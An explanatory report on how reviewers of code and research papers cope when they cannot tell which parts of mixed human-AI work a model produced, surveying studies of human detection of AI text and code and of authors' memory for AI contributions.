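# Human oversight when reviewers cannot tell which parts of the work the AI did

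## What is mixed human-AI work, and why would a reviewer want to know who did which part?

Mixed human-AI work is any text, program or report to which both a person and an AI model contributed. The model is nearly always a large language model (LLM), a system that writes prose or code in response to instructions. Such work is now routine. According to Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), models generated 75% of new code at the company by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approved it.

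A submitter puts work forward under their own name, and a reviewer checks it before a team merges it or a journal publishes it. Reviewers of mixed work normally see only the finished product, with nothing to show which lines came from the submitter and which from the model. Provenance is information about who or what produced each part. How much its absence matters depends partly on how review works in the field.

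### Who reviews whom

Software teams keep a program's code in a shared repository. A developer who wants to change it opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone else examines before the team merges them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. The author or an automatic tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and comment on them. The author replies and revises, and the reviewers accept, reject or wait for another round. Inside a company, the reviewer is a colleague whose code the author may later review. In an open-source project, where anyone may propose changes, the reviewer is often a maintainer with lasting responsibility for part of the program, and the submitter may be a stranger. Besides catching defects, reviewers use the process to pass on knowledge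 and to keep up with what the program now does.

Scientific peer review involves more people and more layers of review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submitted papers and 17,886 reviewers. The reviewers are researchers in the same field, and many had their own papers under review in the same round. Each reviewer reads their assigned papers, writes a report with a score for each, and recommends a decision to an area chair. The area chair monitors the quality of the reports, leads the discussion and writes a summary called a meta-review. More senior chairs help decide the outcome.

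Mixed human-AI work can appear at every level of peer review. Authors may use a model to write papers, reviewers to write reports, and area chairs to write meta-reviews. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 75 of the 160 area chairs who responded had used an LLM for their duties. At ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, one detection program classified 24% of reviews as fully AI-generated and another classified 5%, according to *Sem-Detect* (2026). The organisers of ICML, a similar conference, barred some reviewers from using LLMs. They let others use one to understand a paper or polish their own prose, but not to judge the paper. Every reviewer remained responsible for their whole review, whatever tools they used.

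AI-assisted writing has no standard procedure. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one well-documented form, found in CoAuthor, a collection of 1,447 writing sessions. Writers recruited online started from a prompt. Until the essay was done, they could write alone or ask GPT-3, an early LLM, for a suggested sentence, which they accepted or rejected. Some also edited the sentences they had accepted, so authorship could change between sentences and even within one. The reviewer of such a text is whoever receives it, perhaps a teacher, an editor or a client, and often nobody has the formal job of reviewing it.

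### Six ways of mixing

Bevendorff and colleagues ran a shared task, a competition in which research teams try out their software on the same data, at PAN and ELOQUENT, two evaluation labs for text analysis. One part of it required software to sort documents into six categories. The organisers drew the categories with ethical and intellectual accountability in mind, and filled them mostly from existing collections:

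- Fully human-written.
- Human-written, then machine-polished, also known as AI-edited. A person drafts and a model rewords. In one collection, researchers told models to alter anything from 1% to 75% of the words.
- Machine-written, then machine-humanized. A model writes the text, and a model then disguises it to look less like model output. The organisers made 3,000 peer reviews this way.
- Human-initiated, then machine-continued. A person writes the opening and a model carries on.
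- Deeply mixed. Human and machine passages alternate, as in the CoAuthor essays. For another collection, researchers cut passages out of school essays and had a model fill the gaps.
- Machine-written, then human-edited. In the main example, 18 professional writers revised paragraphs that models had generated.

One category on the list, machine-humanized text, may contain no human writing at all, while unedited model output has no category. Each category also covers at most two steps, but ordinary work has more. For example, when the organisers collected samples from their own daily use of LLMs, they started with human drafts, had GPT-4o polish them, and then edited the results by hand.

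Code adds a further difficulty because one submission can fall into several categories at once. Suppose a model writes the main function and the tests that check its results, and a developer then rewrites a third of the function. The developer submits the code as a 400-line pull request, which a colleague must approve before the team merges it.

The function is machine-written, then human-edited. The tests are fully generated, and the request as a whole is deeply mixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar request, with human-written scaffolding, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. It warns that a single label for the whole request is simple but hides this mix. The label "AI-assisted" would be accurate here, but a colleague who read it would not know that the tests came from the same source as the code they check.

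### Three things a reviewer may not know

The colleague may not know whether the developer used AI at all, which parts the model produced, or whether any person understood and checked those parts. These are separate gaps, and each occurs in practice.

In the simplest case, a reviewer does not know that AI played any part in the work. Sasha Levin, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), once used an LLM to generate a patch, or proposed change. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux, he surprised several developers when he described this in a conference talk, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch.

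*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers rarely see who or what produced each line of code. They guess from the description of the request, the tests, the history of saved versions and signs that someone adapted the code by hand. Submitters may not know much more than reviewers do. Programmers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble telling generated code from their own once the two were mixed in the same file.

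When Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company about how code review had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 49% said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% said this happened less often. One reviewer they interviewed described asking authors why they had done something and being told that "AI just did this and I left it like that."

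Whether the developer used AI, which parts it wrote and whether the developer understands the code are largely separate questions, although a complete map of the parts would also answer the first. If the developer only ticks a box to say that AI helped, the colleague doesn't learn that the model wrote the tests. If the editing software logged the origin of all 400 lines, the colleague could find the generated tests at once but wouldn't know whether the developer had read them. If the developer explains every line, including the reason for each test, that is good evidence of understanding, but the model could have written all of the code or none of it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, make the same point about newcomers to a project, who may use AI heavily and still understand, validate and take responsibility for what they submit.

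In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) listed eleven kinds of information that reviewers want and assessed which ones a coding agent's log could supply. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a repository, edits files and runs tests largely by itself, and its log records each step. The log directly supplies provenance, meaning the agent, the model and the task the agent received. It supplies only part of the evidence that the change works, because the reviewer must still judge whether a passing test exercised the change. It supplies no specialised expertise. The analysis is based on earlier literature, and the team has not yet tested the idea with reviewers. The gap would be wider for the 400-line request, because an agent's log covers only what the agent did. It would omit the third of the function that the developer rewrote by hand and whatever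 the developer thought about the rest.

Some open-source projects already treat understanding a contribution and disclosing its origin as separate obligations. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to understand their entire submission and be ready to respond to comments, and separately to be open about where the content came from. OpenInfra, a foundation for open-source infrastructure software, requires an accountable human who fully understands the work, and separately requires contributors to record any material use of AI.

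### What a reviewer would do with provenance

Of the eleven needs that Estes and colleagues listed, only provenance has no counterpart in studies of code review from before AI. Reviewers used to know whose code they were reading because the person named on the request had usually written it. They want that information back so they can decide where to look for errors, give credit, and find who must answer for the work.

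Reviewers ration their attention when they look for errors. They have long read some people's code more closely than others', based on seniority and past quality, but Newman and colleagues found that this stops working when the reviewer cannot tell how involved the author was. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 practitioners chose the two things they would most like to receive up front with a pull request. For mainly AI-written requests, 35.6% chose a summary of what was generated and what was manually edited, compared with 11.7% for human-written ones. Even for AI-written requests, more of them (47.7%) wanted a clear statement of what the change was for.

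Credit includes authorship, grades, promotion and reputation. When these are at stake, the submitter may have reason not to disclose their use of AI. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which over half of employees admitted to concealing their use of AI and presenting its output as their own.

Being accountable for a piece of work means having to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of practitioners said unclear ownership would make them stop reviewing an AI-written request and ask for more information, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. About twice as many wanted a statement from the submitter such as "I can explain and maintain this change" when AI had written the code (33.9% against 16.3%), but the share who wanted a named maintenance owner was nearly the same in both cases. These are stated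 preferences about requests that AI had mostly written, and AI wrote a smaller share of the 400-line example.

The amount of detail needed depends on the purpose. To decide which lines to check most closely, the colleague would need to know who wrote which ones before approving the code. Whoever decides on the developer's promotion would need only a rough division of labour, but it would have to cover who had the idea as well as who typed the code. For accountability, naming one person may be enough, provided that person agrees to be responsible.

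### Two starting positions

Many professional reviewers think they need to know which parts of the work came from AI. The kernel's developers write in their guidelines that reviewers' time is scarce, and that knowing which portions came from people and which from tools helps conserve it. Practitioners told Rahman and colleagues that generated code can look clean and idiomatic while containing a subtle error, and that when something seems off "there's no author intent to appeal to." A reviewer who finds a strange line in a person's code can ask that person what it was for. If a model wrote the line and the developer never considered it, no one is well placed to answer, and it helps the reviewer to know that from the start.

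The opposing view is that reviewers should judge the work itself, regardless of how it was made. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* says that open source has thrived for decades by judging each contribution on its technical merits, and that AI-generated code "should be treated no differently." Others reach a similar view because they doubt that limits on AI can be enforced. Some of the ICML reviewers whom Kim and colleagues surveyed thought that unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors," and wanted oversight of the quality of reviews rather than the method behind them. Linus Torvalds (2026), who created the Linux kernel, argued on its mailing list in January 2026 that people who send in AI slop, meaning careless machine output, will not label it, so documentation of this kind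 serves only "good actors." His argument concerns how much labels can achieve, and honest contributors can still use them. Reviewers who always demand extra checks of AI-written code, whatever evidence comes with it, may also waste effort and unfairly penalise people who had validated their work properly.

In practice, reviewers have never judged work purely on its merits. For human-written requests, 77.9% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said that the author's track record affected their initial trust. Reviewers have limited time and can't test every behaviour, so they use the source of a line as a hint about where errors are likely. If they could check everything, they would learn nothing more about errors from knowing the source. The hint is useful only if the source predicts where errors are or which ones reviewers overlook, and experiments can settle whether it does.

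People who see no need to know who did which part can settle accountability by saying that the submitter signed the work and answers for all of it, as ICML's reviewers had to. Credit is harder for them to settle. The colleague can tell from the code and its behaviour that the function works, but not how much credit the developer deserves.

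## Can readers tell which parts a model wrote?

A reviewer who has no record of who wrote what can still try to tell by reading. Most researchers have tested an easier version of this task, in which people read a text written entirely by either a person or a model and say which wrote it. If half of the texts come from each source, people who guess will be right about 50% of the time.

### Whole texts

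In early studies, readers often did little better than guessing. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) asked crowd workers to judge short excerpts, half of them machine-written. When the workers chose a "definitely" rating, it was "definitely human" over 70% of the time. A more expert group did better, judging just over 70% of the longest excerpts correctly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises later results. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants judged self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy. Training raised accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%. Readers judging poetry were right 46.6% of the time, and they rated the models' poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

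Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report a similar failure with news. They built JudgeGPT, a website on which 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements of news fragments. Participants rated each fragment on one slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and on another from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate", since a model can write up a true story and a person can invent one. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small open models supplied the machine-written fragments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average human-or-machine rating for every model fell between 0.44 and 0.55, and ratings of human and machine text did not differ reliably (p = 0.38).

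This is weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of participants. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so the comparison probably includes only around 50 judgements of human text, and could easily miss a real difference. The published counts also conflict. Loth and colleagues report that 1,054 people each judged at least five fragments, which would give more than 5,000 judgements.

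Some readers do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether a person or a model had written non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and Scientific American. Models wrote the other half to match the titles, subtitles and lengths of the published ones. The team first tested five readers on 60 articles. The four who rarely or never used LLMs for writing scored close to chance. The fifth, who edited LLM text every day, was almost perfect. The team then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth reader's, and they did about as well. Recruiting by background makes the finding more convincing than if the team had picked out the top scorers afterwards.

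The four inexperienced readers labelled 56.7% of the generated articles as AI, but also 51.7% of the human-written ones. The experienced readers labelled 92.7% of the generated articles and 4.0% of the human-written ones as AI. If half the articles in a set were generated, an inexperienced reader's "AI" label would be right about 52% of the time, and an experienced reader's about 96%. The inexperienced readers did not realise how badly they were doing and rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5.

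The five experienced readers then judged another 240 articles. The AI-generated ones came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, and o1-pro, then a new OpenAI reasoning model. For the last set, o1-pro received a guide to the clues these readers used and instructions to avoid them. Across all 300 articles, the readers' majority vote misclassified one article.

A pull request or a paper rarely gets five such readers, and individual readers were less reliable than the group. One caught only 16.7% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another wrongly labelled 30% of the human articles in the Claude set as AI-written.

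Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also tested specialists. Their 19 annotators, all native speakers who had studied or worked with language models, averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages, on text from models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen. The team wanted to find the best that people can do, and most of its tasks were easier than a reviewer's. Annotators usually saw two texts, knew that a person had written exactly one, and had to pick the human-written one. In this format, one annotator scored 99.8% on 400 examples of peer reviews, after seeing some examples with the answers.

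A journal editor who receives a single report has no human-written version to compare it with. Wang and colleagues came closer to this situation when they showed annotators one text at a time. One annotator scored 80% on Russian academic summaries and another scored 50.1% on Arabic tweets, although tweets give a reader very little text to judge.

### What feedback taught people

Readers can still choose wrongly when they see a human text and a model's text as a pair. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. Both passages in a pair continued the same original text, one written by its author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants who received no answers until the end chose correctly 55.4% of the time. Those who saw the right answer after every pair averaged 65.1%, and were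 consistently ahead in the second half of the session.

Feedback also made high confidence a better sign of accuracy, though both groups were about equally confident on average. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt surest, and at the top of the seven-point confidence scale they were right less than half the time. With feedback, people who gave the top rating were right much more often.

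Part of the explanation is that people started with wrong ideas about how models write. Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times higher when this was true. The effect was weaker in the group that received feedback. Some people without feedback were wrong so consistently that Milička and colleagues think they were following a fundamentally mistaken rule.

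Reviewers seldom learn whether they were right about which text a model wrote. If an editor suspects that a model wrote a referee's report and the referee denies it, the editor usually never finds out who was right. Each such case can make the editor more confident without making them more accurate.

### Why the scores differ

Knowing the subject does not seem to be enough to tell which texts AI wrote. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a research review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones among passages resembling German theses. Eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had difficulty telling generated abstracts from real ones, and seven instructors judged the origin of student questions with close to chance accuracy.

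Milička and colleagues describe an earlier study in which experienced teachers were slightly better than novices at telling whether a model had written a good student essay, but could not tell with weak ones. The teachers may not have expected a model to write badly.

Experience working with generated prose may help more. The successful readers in Russell and colleagues' study used LLMs for editing, copywriting and creative writing. Frequent AI use in general may not have the same effect, since it did not predict accuracy among the Czech participants. The two studies also differ in text length. A whole article contains many more clues than 100 words, and nobody has tested the same readers on both.

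Genre also affects how well readers recognise generated text. Wang and colleagues' annotators found Wikipedia entries, tweets and summaries hard to judge, and news, student essays and peer reviews much easier. Yet the JudgeGPT participants could not recognise generated news, so genre cannot be the whole explanation. Text from a larger model was easier to spot in some cases and harder in others. One Italian annotator scored 88% against a small Italian model and 100% against GPT-4o, while GPT-4o's Arabic tweets were harder to spot than those of the smaller Qwen2. All of these models were out of date by late 2026, and the scores may not carry over to their successors.

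Readers' attention also declines as they judge more texts. In the JudgeGPT data, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and then fell after about 30, when participants increasingly called everything fake. A reviewer with many submissions may face a similar problem.

### The clues people use

Russell and colleagues asked their readers to explain every decision. Vocabulary came up in 53.1% of the experienced readers' explanations, mostly because models overuse certain words, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure came up in 35.9%, including the habit of listing exactly three things. These readers also noticed flawless grammar, safe and humourless writing, and quotations in which every expert sounded alike. Inexperienced readers mistook any fancy word or neutral tone for a sign of AI, and expected people's writing to be more grammatically correct than models' writing,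 when the opposite was true.

Wang and colleagues' annotators relied more on detail. Human writers tended to give exact figures, names, dates and places, and their texts varied more in length and structure. The models' texts were general and lacked cultural and religious nuances. A text's apparent quality was not a reliable guide to its source, because annotators who could not identify the source tended to prefer the machine's version.

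Any of these clues can stop working. In Russell and colleagues' study, 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles included someone named Emily or Sarah, but o1-pro tended to use the names of real people. People also use the words that readers associate with AI. When the experienced readers mistook human writing for AI writing, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations.

The clues are even harder to interpret when a person and a model have both worked on a text. Suppose a researcher writes a paper and asks a model to polish it. An experienced reader could correctly infer from "crucial" and a neat list of three that a model was involved, but not that it wrote the argument. A person who revises a model's draft can also remove these clues without changing the argument. None of the experiments above tested either case. In Russell and colleagues' hardest set, the model disguised its own article and no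 person edited it.

### Texts with two authors

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) examined writing that was closer to mixed work. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces about remote work, with Claude available as a chatbot. About half saw a notice that an AI detector would analyse the result. 251 judges compared a piece by a warned writer with one by an unwarned writer and picked the one "written by a human". The judges did not know that both writers had used the same chatbot.

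The judges chose the warned writer's piece as the human one in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. By Tabach's test, this small preference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test assumes that the comparisons are independent. The same 41 pieces appeared repeatedly, so a few that happened to sound natural could have produced the whole effect. Claude had also largely written both texts in each comparison, which left little human editing to detect. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of something Claude wrote, the warned writers averaged 0.953 and the unwarned ones 0.978.

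Finding the point where the author changes is a separate, harder task. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), the main experiment on it, predates ChatGPT. It turned the task into a game for university students on an artificial intelligence course. Each round used a ten-sentence passage from a news article, story, recipe or speech. The first sentence was always human-written, but a model might take over at some later point and write the rest. Players saw one sentence at a time, and after each they either continued or declared it machine-written. That declaration ended the round and revealed who had written each sentence.

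Players earned five points for stopping at the model's first sentence, and one point fewer for each sentence they were late. If the model's text began at sentence six, stopping at sentence eight earned three points, and stopping at sentence five earned nothing because a person had written it.

The team analysed 21,646 guesses, after removing those of players who exploited the scoring. Players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance, and averaged 2.08 points, against 1.31 by chance. In rounds that contained generated text, they stopped at a generated sentence 72.3% of the time. In roughly half of those rounds, they noticed the generated text at least one sentence late.

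The conditions favored detection because the generated text came from GPT-2, released in 2019, and CTRL, a model of similar age, both far weaker than anything in common use now. Stories by the larger version of GPT-2 were already harder to detect than those by the smaller one. As a check, the team included passages that switched to a completely different news article. They expected players to spot the switch easily, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of five on these passages.

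Skill varied widely, and practice helped only some players. One group received course credit for taking part and did not improve, even though they saw the answers after every round. Another group improved after receiving a detailed guide to spotting generated text and credit in proportion to their score. The Czech readers had learned from feedback alone, so motivation or the guide may have been why only the second group improved.

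Players did best on recipes, probably because they could check each step against the list of ingredients. An instruction to mix in cream looks suspicious if cream isn't on the list. This check finds mistakes, and it would catch a careless human cook's mistakes just as well.

Everyday mixed work is more complicated than the game, because authorship can change many times, as it did in the CoAuthor essays. Newer datasets record authorship in fine detail. *HACo-Det* (2025) contains human texts in which a model has rewritten some runs of sentences, and *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) labels each sentence by origin. But these datasets are meant to test detection software, and the best evidence on people is still the game with GPT-2.

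### Code

Developers have done no better than chance at recognising generated code. In April 2023, Xu, Ni and colleagues surveyed 21 Python and 23 Java developers with three to five years of programming experience (*Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, 2024). Each person judged 20 functions in their group's language, ten from real software projects and ten that gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had written from short descriptions. Average accuracy was 50% in the Python group and 49.75% in the Java group.

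The developers mistook 58.86% of ChatGPT's functions for human work and 41.59% of the human functions for ChatGPT's. They therefore attributed code to ChatGPT about as often when it was the author (41%) as when a human was (42%), so their answers gave no information about who had written the code.

When Xu and colleagues asked developers how they had decided whether ChatGPT wrote a function, the developers mentioned coding style 18 times, the code's logic 15 times and intuition five times. Some thought ChatGPT used longer variable names, followed naming conventions strictly or wrote simpler functions. The researchers also noticed that ChatGPT's code followed coding standards more strictly, but this was not enough for developers to tell which functions it had written.

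The team made the task harder by removing all comments from the code, because comments are where many reviewers now look for signs of AI. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed Reddit and Hacker News discussions from 2025 in which developers complained about careless AI output. The signs they listed were emojis in comments, comments that narrate every step, wordy style and stray Unicode characters. One wrote that "if the comment has an emoji it's a guarantee". Others were less sure, and one described a comment that "smells like AI but I just can't prove it".

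No one checked these signs against records of who had written the code. Different readers also look for different things. The developers online complained of wordiness, but an instructor quoted in *Editrail* (2026), a study of how programming students use AI, found AI code "too beautiful and concise" for a student. Both may be right, because the developers are comparing the code with a colleague's work and the instructor is comparing it with a beginner's. A reviewer who has never seen the submitter's own code has nothing to compare it with.

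Vanderbilt University's *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) describes an experiment in which 28 developers often did not recognise generated code unless the researchers told them about it. Newer controlled tests are hard to find, but there is more recent evidence from working projects. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) collected 1,786 pull requests that open-source projects had marked as slop by the end of July 2026. Submitters had disclosed their use of AI in 14% of them. Maintainers did not explain most of their decisions, and the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me".

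Maintainers act on their suspicions, but these records cannot show how often they are right. The 86% of requests without disclosure have no independent record of who wrote the code. The collection also leaves out any generated code that maintainers accepted as human-written, like the Linux patch that Sasha Levin described. It consists mostly of work that maintainers disliked, and a failed build is a reason to reject a request no matter who wrote it.

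### Reading the 400-line request

Suppose the colleague reviewing the 400-line pull request has only the code to go on. If the comments narrate every step, and the developer does not usually write that way, the colleague has reason to suspect that a model was involved. Daily experience of generated code might sharpen that judgement, but the evidence that such experience helps comes from prose. If the developer has tidied up the comments, the colleague is in much the same position as the people in Xu and colleagues' survey, and can conclude very little from finding no signs of AI.

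The colleague is unlikely to be able to tell from reading the function which third the developer rewrote. Players of the boundary game had to find only one change of author, and the model was much weaker, yet they located the change less than a quarter of the time. In this function, the developer's lines are mixed with the model's and may use the same variable names and layout. The tests' shared pattern doesn't show that the model generated them, because many people write tests that way too. The colleague also can't tell from the code alone whether the developer read the tests.

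A colleague reviewing a developer's code can notice that a test never tests the case it is named after, or that a function calls something that does not exist elsewhere in the program. These are problems in the code itself, so the colleague can raise them without guessing who wrote the lines. To find out who did, they would have to ask the developer.

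## Do authors remember which parts were their own?

If the colleague asks which lines the model wrote, the developer will have to answer from memory unless someone kept a record. Disclosure, in which submitters state that they used AI and sometimes how, also relies on memory when they write it after finishing the work, so even honest submitters can get it wrong.

The delay between writing and disclosure can be long. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) point out that a journal may introduce a disclosure rule after an author has drafted a paper. Months after a lawyer files a document, a court may ask which parts came from AI.

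### How people work out where an idea came from

Source memory is memory of where something came from, and it can fail even when people remember the thing itself well. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of someone who remembers enjoying a dish but not which restaurant served it. Source memory is worse when people paid little attention at the time or when the possible sources are very similar.

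Psychologists usually explain such errors with the source monitoring framework, which *Monitoring what is real* summarises. According to the framework, memories have no labels giving their source, so people infer it from what the memory contains, such as sights and sounds, a time and place, or traces of their own thinking. For example, someone who remembers hearing a news story but recalls no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio. Memories of things people saw or heard tend to contain more sensory detail and fewer traces of mental effort than memories of things they thought up themselves.

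People also rely on what seems plausible. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics.

A chatbot makes many of these clues less useful. Its text responds to the author's request, often appears in the same window as the author's writing, and reads smoothly. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took ease of reading as a sign that they had produced something themselves.

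Reworking someone else's idea makes it even harder to remember whose it was. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked groups of students to take turns suggesting ideas, such as ways to improve their university. The students then wrote three improvements to some ideas, pictured others in their minds and left the rest alone. A week later, they tried to list only the ideas they had suggested themselves.

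In one of the two experiments, students wrongly claimed as their own an average of 0.62 ideas they had left alone and 1.59 ideas they had improved, out of equal numbers of each. Picturing an idea made almost no difference (0.66). Perfect and Stark think people later confuse improving an idea with inventing one because both take the same kind of mental work. In their earlier experiments, people who improved ideas twice made as many as 13 times the usual number of false claims, and people still made some when offered money to avoid them.

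People can also mistake a machine's contributions for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and later recalled some of the computer's words as their own. The developer of the 400-line pull request rewrote a third of the model's function, which is much like Perfect and Stark's improvement task.

People may not register that a source was an AI. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 German speakers trivia statements on simplified pictures of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written. In a surprise test, participants had an estimated 0% chance of remembering that a statement came from an AI site and a 12% chance of remembering that one came from a human-written site. They also remembered almost nothing about which specific website a statement came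 from, so they may have ignored sources altogether.

### The AI Memory Gap experiment

Zindulka and colleagues tested authors directly, using 184 adults in the US and UK, about three-quarters of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans. They first gave five ideas per problem, each in one to three keywords, and then wrote a sentence explaining each of the 40 ideas. A chatbot running GPT-4.1-mini was available for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination.

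About a week later, the participants took a memory test that fewer than 10% of them had expected. They saw each problem with the sentence they had produced, but not the original keywords. The researchers mixed in 20 sentences the participants had never seen. When participants said they remembered working on a sentence, they were asked whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", and then the same about the sentence. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

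| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. The overall raw scores were lower, at 65.8% for ideas and 72.8% for sentences.

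People did worst when they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words. They correctly identified the idea's source 37.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time. They also made the opposite mistake, attributing 36% of their own ideas to the chatbot when it had written the sentence.

In both kinds of mistake, participants credited the idea to whoever had written the sentence. They could see the sentence during the test but not the idea, so some may have guessed that both came from the same source. That guess is right whenever they did, which could explain the 79.3% for work done entirely with the chatbot. Zindulka and colleagues instead conclude that consistent use of AI supports memory, which also fits the percentages, and they suggest giving AI a stable role.

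Participants remembered the source of sentences much better, but they may have done so partly by recognizing style. In a questionnaire after the test, 58.2% mentioned tone, grammar, length or other features of the writing as clues. The researchers doubt that style explains much, because people in most detection studies score only 50–55%. But these participants were comparing the sentences with their own way of writing, which a stranger could not do.

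Using AI also made people slightly more likely to forget that they had worked on a sentence at all. They recognised about 98% of the sentences they had produced entirely alone and 88% of those for which the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the wording.

Participants were only slightly less confident when AI had been involved. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, confidence about the idea did not predict accuracy. For chatbot ideas written in the participant's own words, more confident answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. At the end, participants overestimated how many of their answers were right, on average by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. A submitter who is sure that an idea was their own may therefore be no more reliable than one who is unsure.

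### Memory, guessing and bias

A correct answer in this test could come from memory or from a guess. To separate the two, the team used a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats each answer as the result of a series of steps and estimates the probability of each step.

In the first step, a person has an estimated 86% chance of recognising the item, whether it is an idea or a sentence. If they recognise it, the chance that they also remember its source is 39% for ideas and 62% for sentences. If they do not remember the source, they guess. People guessed "AI" 43% of the time for ideas, which is a bias towards crediting themselves, and 60% of the time for sentences.

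So when people recognise an idea that was their own, their chance of correctly identifying it as theirs is 0.39 + (0.61 × 0.57), or about 74%. Nearly half of those correct answers are guesses. For a recognised idea from the chatbot, the chance of a correct answer is 0.39 + (0.61 × 0.43), or about 65%.

That average hides a large difference in accuracy on chatbot ideas, which was 37.7% when people had written the sentence themselves and 79.3% when the chatbot had written it. The team first tried to model the answers about ideas and sentences together, but the model could not reproduce how closely the two were linked, so they used a separate tree model for each. These models show that people often guessed, but they cannot explain why people so often claimed a chatbot's idea after writing the sentence themselves.

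### How far the results carry over

The experiment was more artificial than ordinary mixed work. Ideas were typically three words long and sentences 26 words, and participants produced 40 of each in a single session. Someone who spends a month on one argument may remember how it began much better.

When the chatbot was on, participants had to paste its text and could delete words but not type new ones. This let the researchers record where each piece came from, but it also prevented the rewriting that is common in real work. Perfect and Stark's results suggest that rewriting would make the confusion worse.

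The record was also crude, because it counted an idea as made with AI even if a participant thought of it, typed it into the chatbot and pasted back the reply. Participants had only two possible answers, so they could not say that an idea was partly theirs. GPT-4.1-mini was an older model by late 2026, and text from newer models may be easier or harder to confuse with one's own.

Unlike many real authors, participants could not consult their chat history, so the test measured unaided memory. Authors rely on the same kind of memory when they fill in a disclosure form without checking. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka says it is unrealistic to expect students to disclose the details of their AI use from memory, and recommends documenting the process from the start.

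### What programmers know about their own code

Programmers, whom Zindulka and colleagues did not test, have an advantage over essay writers because most use version control, software that saves snapshots of their code, called commits. If a programmer commits their own work before asking a model for changes, they can later see what the model altered. Otherwise, their uncommitted edits and the model's appear as a single set of changes.

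Some of the eight developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* used version control to manage the model's changes, but found that commits did not suit such small and frequent edits. One found it "annoying" when their own uncommitted code got mixed up with the model's. Another tried to commit after each of the model's changes, but found this tedious and often forgot. This developer also tended to forget what they had done after long sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent. All eight were in their twenties, and no one tested how often they confused the model's code with their own.

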